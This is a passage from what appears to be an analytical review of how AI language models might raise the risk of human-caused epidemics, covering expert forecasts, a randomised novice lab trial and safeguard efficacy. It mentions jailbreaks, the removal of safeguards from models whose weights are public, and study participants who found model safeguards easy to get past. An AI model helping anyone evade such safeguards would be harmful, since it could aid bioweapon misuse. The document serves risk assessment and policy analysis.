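For science graduates, Righetti's intervals give a σ of 1.12 for L and 1.40 for R. If L and R are independent, the 90% interval for L × R runs from 1/19 of the median to 19 times the median. A correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, raises that factor from 19 to 37 and more than doubles the mean, but leaves the median unchanged.

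A negative correlation would have the opposite effect. For example, if attempts became more common, police and suppliers might watch more closely, which would lower O. The model has no formal correlations. Righetti instead adjusts O and R by judgement, which keeps the model simple enough for readers to change. But these adjustments correct only the central values, so the intervals are still too narrow if the remaining errors tend to go in the same direction.

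### Eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He recruited the experts by convenience, but chose people whose published work suggested different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its earlier survey, and Righetti did not know their opinions. He advised each reviewer to spend about five hours, and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

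After the reviewers had given their ranges for the factors and their overall estimates, Righetti circulated a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, pointed out clear errors and inconsistencies to the people who had made them, and let all the reviewers revise their estimates. The table compares his medians with the reviewers' overall estimates:

| | Model | Median expert | Median of all eleven |
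|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, baseline | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Annual chance, laboratory and planning help | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths, baseline | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths, laboratory and planning help | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers mostly agreed with the baseline but expected AI to raise the risk less than the model does. The median expert thought laboratory and planning help would increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with an increase from 89,000 to 981,000 in the model. But when discovery help was added, the experts' median for expected deaths was 68,000, higher than Righetti's 52,000.

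The reviewers behind these medians disagreed a lot. On some factors, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The median reviewer's upper estimate was about 10 times the lower one for the number of capable people, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 times for expected deaths.

The published group ranges also understate the disagreement, because Righetti took the median of the reviewers' lower ends and the median of their upper ends. For example, three people who answered 1–2%, 10–20% and 40–80% would produce a group range of 10–20%, even though two of them put the value outside that range. Pooling the three distributions would give a range from about 1% to almost 80%.

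In written comments, reviewers challenged some of the assumptions that matter most. Three questioned raising R in the AI scenario, which accounts for almost half of the increase. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, and two argued the opposite. Five doubted that O was useful to estimate, and one reviewer thought it was too closely tied to laboratory success to estimate separately.

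The most important criticism is that Righetti keeps E and D the same for all three groups. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster thought the chance of escalation should differ between groups. One reviewer expected molecular biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates, because they would choose and handle a virus better. If epidemics started by biologists killed 100 times as many people as those started by anyone else, the AI scenario would only double expected deaths, because most of the new attackers would be in the less harmful groups. A factor of 100 may be too large, since an epidemic in this model must kill at least 10,000 people however it starts. But even a smaller difference would make helping novices less dangerous than the model implies.

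The agreement on the baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and seen his estimates. Someone unsure whether R should be 0.03 or 3 per million has an obvious reason to stay near the estimate they have already seen. Righetti defends this as a trade-off, since the reviewers got far more evidence than people answering an ordinary survey. They also saw a list of probabilities of familiar rare events, such as the one-in-a-million annual chance of being struck by lightning. Such lists can change people's estimates a lot without necessarily making them more accurate.

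The reviewers were asked for quick guesses about the number of capable people and the likelihood of an attack before they reached the evidence on each factor. Comparing those guesses with their final answers would show how much the draft changed their estimates. A new panel could test the effect directly if half its members received the evidence without Righetti's numbers.

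## What forecasters said about AI and human-caused epidemics

Righetti built his estimate from six factors. One of his sources, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also asked people to estimate the total risk directly. The institute describes the survey as the largest study ever of expert views on how large language models might enable the use of bioweapons.

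### The panel and the question

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The institute recruited its 46 experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Most of the experts had a doctorate. The institute invited the 22 superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

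People who choose to work on biosecurity may be more worried about it than other biologists are, but the superforecasters, who had no such stake in the subject, gave similar results. That is a little surprising, because in the institute's 2022 tournament experts had put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at about twice the superforecasters' figure. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports, however, that both groups in that tournament thought biology less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons.

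Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. Since each would kill more than 100,000 people, that implies at least 300 expected deaths a year.

### The capability scenarios

The institute then described thirteen capabilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked respondents to estimate the 2028 risk given each one. In one scenario, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In another, AI performed strongly on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Respondents also considered AI that enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus.

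| What respondents assumed | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Several other capabilities raised the median forecast about as much as the virology test did. An annual risk of 1.5% means a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, compared with 3% at an annual risk of 0.3%.

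The troubleshooting test was a sensible choice of benchmark. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI judges it much more informative about real danger than two widely used sets of biology questions, partly because it targets tacit knowledge. But the test measures what a model can do alone. In a Scale AI study of biology tasks, the best language model alone often did better than novices who had a model to help them.

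This makes it odd that the median risk in the table was slightly higher for a high test score than for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus with AI's help. The second result would clearly mean the barrier had fallen, whereas the first would only suggest that it might have. The difference may be noise, since only 46 experts answered. Or the experts may have intended it, because a model that rivals the best virologists might help skilled attackers too, while a model that teaches novices might add little to what a trained biologist can already do. They may also have treated the test score as a sign of how fast AI was advancing in general.

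### What a conditional forecast shows

TIME's headline for the survey was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". By then a model had already passed the virology threshold, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. The forecasts don't support applying the fivefold increase to the real world on that basis, because respondents who put the risk at 1.5% did not say how much of the increase came from the ability that the test measures.

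The starting figure of 0.3% also needs care. It is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for some chance that AI will pass the test. If *p* is that chance, and *q* is the risk if AI does not pass, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of passing would have to put *q* at about 0.17%, making the risk with the capability nine times the risk without it, rather than five. The equation also limits *p* to 20%, because a higher value would make *q* negative. The survey's medians may not all describe the same person, but a *p* below 20% fits the respondents' belief that the capability was years away.

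That belief is also why the condition is so informative. If someone expects AI to reach a given level after 2030, learning that it did so in early 2026 is evidence that progress is much faster than they thought. By 2028 there might then be far better models, with abilities that the test never measured.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is advancing quickly, in which case the annual risk of an epidemic in 2028 is 0.9%. Otherwise the risk is 0.1%. The average is 0.3%. The forecaster expects AI to pass the test by early 2026 with a probability of 60% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. If AI does pass, the chance that progress is fast becomes

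(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 80%

and the risk becomes 0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 0.74%. The forecast has more than doubled, although in this example the ability to troubleshoot experiments doesn't help any attacker. The test result has only revealed which world the forecaster is in.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is the added risk the capability would cause if the forecasts are read causally, but on an evidential reading, some of it reflects what the result reveals about other things that affect the risk. The result can also lower the forecast if respondents expect governments to react by improving their defences.

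The Forecasting Research Institute captions the same chart differently in its summary of the study and in the paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The summary describes the risk "if certain evaluation results were achieved" in early 2026, while the paper describes the risk "if the evaluation were performed" then. "Achieved" suggests that the ability is new, but "performed" leaves open that models had it for some time before anyone checked, in which case attackers may have had longer to use it. These are captions and not the survey question, but a respondent could reasonably give different answers to the two.

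A survey can separate the causal part by fixing the news and varying only who has access to the model. Respondents could answer three questions:

1. What is the risk in 2028?
2. What is the risk if a company announces in early 2026 that its model has passed the test, but no model with that ability is available to anyone outside the company before 2029?
3. What is the risk if the company makes the same announcement and releases the model to the public?

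If the answers were 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.5%, the 0.8-percentage-point rise from the second to the third would be the effect of public access. The 0.4-point rise from the first to the second would mostly come from respondents learning about AI progress. The second question is slightly artificial, since a respondent has to assume that every other developer also withholds public access. It would help to ask respondents what else they expect to be true if AI passes the test, such as how good the best models will be in 2028.

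Which figure matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the causal effect, because withholding the model won't slow down the rest of the field. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store can use the conditional forecast, because it needs to know the total risk, whatever its causes.

The institute told TIME that it planned to ask forecasters again once the condition in their conditional forecasts had come true, to check whether they meant what those forecasts implied. In its later survey around a laboratory trial, which had a different mix of respondents and a slightly broader outcome, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%.

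### The forecast effect of safeguards

For the safeguard questions, respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus. They estimated the risk with two kinds of protection in place.

One applied to AI models. Developers would have to keep the most capable models proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They would also have to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Jailbreak protection depends on keeping the weights private, because a person who has them can remove a model's safeguards entirely.

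The other applied to companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order. Major economies would legally require them to check their customers' identities and screen orders for suspicious sequences.

With both safeguards in place, the median expert's forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. This removed about nine tenths of the risk the capability had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). In the 10% scenario, the safeguards also brought the risk back close to 0.3%.

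Screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the safeguards would lower the risk even in a world without the AI capability. The 0.1-point difference between the risk with both the capability and the safeguards (0.4%) and the risk with neither (0.3%) therefore understates what AI would add with the safeguards in place. If the safeguards alone would cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.15%, for example, AI would still add 0.25 points. The survey supports the claim that the safeguards could offset most of the increase in risk, but it is weaker support for the claim that they would stop AI from being dangerous.

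These forecasts are closer to causal estimates than the capability forecasts are, because the capability stays the same while the safeguards change. But the adoption of safeguards would still be evidence about other things that affect the risk. If governments had all passed screening laws by 2028, they would probably have taken other precautions against epidemics too. They might also have passed the laws because of a frightening near miss, which would suggest that attempts were more common than respondents had thought.

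The larger doubt is whether the measures would exist and work. Screening in the United States was largely voluntary for decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how this began to change, as the Biden administration made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, and the Trump administration issued an order that emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. A funding condition doesn't cover buyers without federal money, so it falls well short of the legal duty across major economies that respondents were imagining. Nearly 90% of the participants in Scale AI's study also reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive biological information from the models, despite their safeguards. If novices had so little trouble, those safeguards were much weaker than the 0.4% forecast assumes. The forecast is best read as an estimate of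 what good safeguards could achieve.

### What the median hides

The error bars on the study's main chart are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They indicate how much the experts' median of 0.3% might move if the institute had recruited another 46 experts of the same kind. Neither the median nor the error bars show how far the experts disagreed. When 46 answers are ranked by size, the standard interval runs from roughly the 17th to the 30th, and the other 32 answers could lie anywhere outside it.

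The later survey shows more clearly how much respondents disagreed on this kind of question. The median was also 0.3%, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the panel spanned a factor of 200. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean for the whole panel would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median. TIME attributed the original survey's figures to the "average" expert, which hides the difference between the mean and the median.

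Comparing two medians can also be misleading. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1.5% and 5%. The middle expert goes from 0.3% to 1.5% when told that AI has passed the test, and nobody else changes their forecast. The median rises fivefold because one person in five changed their mind. Now suppose instead the middle expert stays at 0.3% and the other four multiply their forecasts by five. The median doesn't move, although the mean goes from 1.4% to 6.6%. To find out how much a typical respondent thinks the capability matters, an analyst should calculate each person's increase and take the median of those.

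A median can also fall between two groups of experts and represent neither. The institute asked what share of science graduates could obtain the genetic material for a dangerous virus if companies had no legal duty to screen orders. The median expert said 10%, but Righetti notes that a large cluster gave far higher figures, and that some of them cited unpublished tests of the companies' defences. If those tests are sound, the cluster has information that the rest of the panel lacks, and the median does not reflect it. The disagreement also matters for the safeguards, because an expert who thinks that nine in ten graduates would already fail to get the material has less reason to expect much from a screening law than one who thinks most would succeed.

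### Comparison with the lone-attacker model

The survey and Righetti's model differ in scope:

| | Survey | Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the epidemic | Anyone, including states | One to five people acting alone |
| Accidents | Included under the institute's definition | Excluded |
| Deaths | More than 100,000 | More than 10,000 |
| AI condition | A model matches the best virology team on a test | AI helps novices in a laboratory trial and with planning |
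| Annual risk | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% | 0.15%, rising to 1.05% |

The institute specified in its later survey that "human-caused" includes accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks. The 0.3% therefore covers accidents as well as misuse, which affects how to interpret the fivefold increase. If accidents made up half of the 0.3% and AI did not change their risk, the risk of a deliberate epidemic would have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%, to bring the total to 1.5%. AI might also increase accidents, for example by helping more people with little safety training to do virology.

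Applying the survey's death threshold to Righetti's estimate would lower it only from 0.15% to about 0.14%, if his 90% interval for an epidemic's death toll describes the spread of possible epidemics. That interval starts at 100,000 deaths, which is the survey's threshold, so 95% of the epidemics in his model would meet it.

With the thresholds matched, every epidemic in Righetti's model would also count in the survey. If both estimates were right, states, larger groups and accidents combined would account for about 0.16% a year, which seems low. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release. If it was one, and it killed more than 100,000 people, one such event in about 50 years suggests a rate near 2% a year. A single disputed case is weak evidence, and laboratories may be safer now. Still, it seems more likely that the survey's median is too low, or that Righetti's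 estimate for lone attackers is too high, than that all other sources combined pose about the same risk as lone attackers.

A better comparison assumes in both methods that half of non-experts can make a virus. Under that condition, the median expert forecast a 1.25% risk. Righetti's model gives 1.7% if laboratory success is set to 50% for science graduates and his other baseline values stay the same. It gives 6.9% if success is set to 50% for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology, because people without science degrees outnumber those with them ten to one. Whether the two methods roughly agree or differ by a factor of five therefore depends on who counts as a non-expert.

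Even close agreement would be weak confirmation, because Righetti used the same 68 people's answers as evidence for several of his factors. Those answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Respondents implied that about 11% of biologists with doctorates could make a virus, and their answers on willingness ranged from 1 to 100 attempts per million such people a year. Combined with Righetti's values for the remaining factors, the lowest rate gives an annual risk of 0.2% from biologists alone, which is most of the median forecast for all human causes combined. The highest gives 22%, or an epidemic every four or five years. Some respondents may have expected many attempts but a low total risk because they thought almost no released virus would spread. Others probably never compared their answers. Showing respondents the total implied by their own factors, as Righetti later did with his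 eleven reviewers, would have revealed the mismatch while they could still change their forecasts.

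## How accurate the forecasts have been

A forecaster's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Only some forecasts can be easily checked against what happened. Forecasts of a test score, a trial result or the date when AI reaches a certain level have definite answers, often within a few years. A forecast that a human-caused epidemic has a 0.3% chance of happening in 2028 is hard to check, because if none happens, the people who said 0.03% and the people who said 3% will both look right.

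Waiting longer hardly helps to show which forecasts are accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. They give a quiet year probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5% respectively, so each quiet year shifts the odds towards the first forecaster by only about 1.2%. Shifting the odds by a factor of 20 would take roughly 250 quiet years in a row. Smaller attacks are also too rare to provide much evidence. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history, compared with a huge number of cyberattacks.

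The forecasts that can be scored therefore cover what AI can do and how much it helps people, but not how much harm results.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best test so far is a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors.

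The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks everyone worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

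Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people who could use language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

A difference of one person is very weak evidence about which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The models could therefore have helped quite a lot in relative terms without the trial detecting it.

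The result is more informative about percentage points. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 10 points worse with language models to about 7 points better. Righetti's threshold for laboratory help is a gain of 10 points, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of it. However, his threshold allows three months, and this trial lasted two.

The secondary results were somewhat better for the group with language models:

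- In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures for that task were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).
- Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with language models completed 21 of them.

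After the trial, the team also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The team had not registered this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it uses information that a count of nine successes leaves out, and it probably gives a better estimate of the size of the effect.

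In Righetti's model, multiplying laboratory success by the uplift of 1.32 for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology would raise the annual chance of an epidemic only from a baseline of 0.16% to about 0.18%. Using the top of the interval, 2.35, would raise it to 0.22%. The increases are small because biologists with doctorates account for most of the baseline risk.

The trial may underestimate what AI could do for a determined attacker. Two in five participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti points out that such a trial measures the combination of a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the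 tasks into one continuous project, so the 6.6% success rate without AI is compatible with Righetti's estimate of 1% for science graduates.

### What the forecasters expected

During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each trial group that would complete the core tasks. The last column is the second median divided by the first.

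| | Internet only | With language models | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Everyone's medians were too high, and the superforecasters' were closest.

These results are only weak evidence about who forecasts best. The difference between the superforecasters and all the experts combined was not statistically significant for either success rate (p = 0.73 without language models and 0.24 with them). When the institute repeatedly resampled the respondents at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same in just over three quarters of the samples.

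The ranking also depends on which quantity is scored. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they expected the smallest relative improvement from AI. Their implied uplift of 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.32. This may be luck, because the 1.3 is a ratio of two medians and need not match any one virologist's view. Still, their ratio was a better estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk than the superforecasters' ratio.

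Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents learned the results and forecast again. Their median annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop this small is weak evidence, since the institute's main text gives the first median for all 77 respondents as 0.3% but a footnote mentions 0.2%. The individual changes are better evidence that the results affected the forecasts. Of the 65 respondents, 26 lowered their forecasts, 9 raised them and 30 left them unchanged. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

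Respondents were reasonable not to lower their forecasts further. When the institute asked about a future trial with newer models, the median risk forecast was 0.3% if 5% of people succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. Those three points lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to the case where nobody succeeds gives a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that most of the risk respondents saw after the trial came from people who don't need a chatbot to do laboratory work, or from accidents.

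### Would newer models do better?

The language models used in the trial are now more than a year old. According to METR, companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, so a company cannot repeat it before every release. Righetti proposes running such a trial every six months and checking the quicker tests against it.

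There is already some evidence that a repeat would find more uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task, which people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with language models as completing this step correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

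If all 60 people who reached this step had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But many of the failures followed bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

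The forecasters expected much slower improvement. After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of the respondents gave figures between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. They seem to have added a little to the latest result, which works well when progress is slow.

Other evidence from the past year is harder to interpret. One source is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither finding contradicts the Active Site trial, since writing a workable plan is only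 part of the job and four of 77 people in that trial also succeeded.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical project with the company's new model, Beam, or with a rival, Kimi K3. Reviewers checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, because the sample was small and included an extreme result. That conclusion does not follow, because a small, noisy sample leaves the uplift unknown, and comparing two models cannot show how much either one adds to an internet search. Laboratory trials would be much more useful, and Reflection says it is in the early stages of conducting them for more capable models.

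### The forecast that failed within months

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test in the institute's original survey. The test's developers wrote its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

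This error of at least five years fits a wider pattern of underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself predicted in March 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

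Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey that asked people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI uses to estimate cyber risk, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One-year forecasts of benchmark scores are often usable, but forecasts of when AI will match experts may be wrong almost immediately.

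Many superforecasters start by assuming that things will change slowly and that difficult projects will mostly fail. This may explain both why they came closest to the trial's low success rates and why they were the slowest to anticipate AI progress. If so, their accuracy in the trial is weaker evidence that they understand laboratory work than it first appears.

### What errors in opposite directions mean

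AI passed the virology test sooner than forecasters expected, and it helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected. The models available in the Active Site trial included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on that test of laboratory troubleshooting, but few if any more participants finished the work with AI than without it.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.2% if AI does not pass a test. The forecaster thinks AI has a 10% chance of passing it by next year, and that passing would multiply the risk by five. The overall forecast is

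0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1.0% = 0.28%

Now suppose AI is certain to pass, but passing multiplies the risk by only 1.4. The true risk is then 0.2% × 1.4, or 0.28%, which matches the forecast even though the forecaster underestimated the chance of passing and overestimated the effect of passing. If AI passes the test and a company then uses the forecaster's conditional answer, it will put the risk at 1.0%, more than three times too high.

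A forecaster's overall forecast can therefore be more reliable than the conditional forecasts that led to it. This is a problem for risk estimates based on benchmarks, because they rely on those conditional forecasts. For instance, if SaferAI's experts treat success on a benchmark task as success in the real world, their estimates will rise too much whenever a model scores higher.

Some correction to forecasts is sensible, but it is unclear how much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The pooled estimate for laboratory work was 1.32. An analyst could use this gap to scale down an expert's estimate of laboratory uplift when it rests on computer tests alone. But making that reduction permanent would be risky, because the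 laboratory trial involved early models and people still learning to use them, and the benefits may appear later than the gains in test scores. The best approach is to assume that models will reach a benchmark level earlier than forecasters say, reduce the laboratory uplift expected at that level, and revise the reduction after each new trial.

### Experts have predicted attacks that never came

Past surveys are another reason to distrust high estimates. In 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, in which 85 specialists estimated the chance of attacks somewhere in the world over the next ten years. Their average estimates were 29% for a nuclear attack, 33% for a biological one, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one.

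No nuclear, radiological or major biological attack followed the survey, but in 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The survey's four estimates add up to an expected 1.3 kinds of attack. That looks fairly accurate if Ghouta counts, since one kind of attack happened, but too high if only attacks by terrorists are relevant, since none on that scale happened.

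Even then the evidence is modest. A sceptic might have given each of the four kinds of attack a 3% chance. If the four are independent, the survey's figures imply a 20% chance that none of them would happen, and the sceptic's imply 89%. Ten years without any such attack would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of about 4.4. If Ghouta counts as one of these attacks, the same calculation favours the survey by a factor of about 3.2.

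The survey is a good argument against simply asking security specialists how likely an attack is, but a weaker one against the newer method, which checks estimates against historical frequencies. For example, the specialists' average of 33% over ten years is about 4% a year. Some of them might have lowered their figures if asked how many serious plots that would require and how many had occurred in the previous decade.

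### Attackers who adapt

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox were members of the National Research Council committee that criticised the US government's bioterrorism assessment. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they extended the committee's objection about adaptive attackers. They argued that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because their probabilities depend on what they know, while an attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker can study the defences and choose an option the experts thought unlikely.

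Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that an attacker will use route A and a 20% chance of route B, and that either route works half the time. A safeguard on A would cut its success rate to 5%. A simple model then puts the attacker's overall chance at

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

That is a large fall from 50%, but if the attacker notices the safeguard and switches to B, the chance of success is still 50%.

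This is a serious problem for estimates of how much one company's safeguards help. An analyst can partly address it by calculating the result twice, once with the experts' probabilities and once assuming the attacker always takes the best remaining route. In the example, the results are 14% and 50%. The committee similarly recommended modelling attackers' choices as decisions.

Real attackers do not always choose well, so the second answer is usually too pessimistic. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, carried out its subway attack much less effectively than it had planned. But a good AI planner could help attackers compare their options and so bring them closer to the adversary Brown and Cox had in mind. The simple calculation is therefore likely to become less reliable as AI improves. Fixed attack probabilities are less of a problem for estimating the baseline risk, because the analyst is not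 asking how attackers would respond to a new defence.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that estimates of human extinction from AI are only guesses expressed as numbers, because they are based neither on how often similar events have happened nor on a well-tested theory of how they happen. A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster could overestimate every rare risk many times over and still score almost as well.

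Misuse is better suited to forecasting than extinction because some of its factors have good evidence behind them. The objection still applies to factors with weak evidence, especially the number of people who would attempt misuse and the chance that a released virus would spread.

Skill at forecasting questions that resolve quickly may not carry over to forecasts of misuse risk either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Willingness to attack depends far more on politics and culture than on benchmark scores, so a forecaster who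 has been right about AI progress may not be especially good at predicting it.

Some defenders of forecasting point out that governments and companies have to decide anyway, and that a decision made without a stated probability still implies one. But stating a probability does not make it accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer instead to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. Karger similarly advises testing a decision with each group's numbers.

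The Active Site surveys directly test whether picking good forecasters would narrow that range. The Forecasting Research Institute identified the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial's laboratory results most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. In the first survey, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

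## Applying the method to cyberattacks

The method should suit cyberattacks better than bioterrorism. Criminals attack computers every day, so an analyst can often start from a record of attempts instead of guessing how many people would try. The two most detailed applications so far are a July 2026 study of destructive computer worms, a rare kind of attack, and SaferAI's nine models, most of which cover more common crimes.

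### A model of computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, partly because there are precedents. In 2017 North Korea released WannaCry, which infected about 230,000 computers, and Russia released NotPetya, which infected about 670,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. Both could have done far more damage, but a researcher found a way to halt WannaCry after seven hours, and Russia had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. The worst case might have cost around $100 billion.

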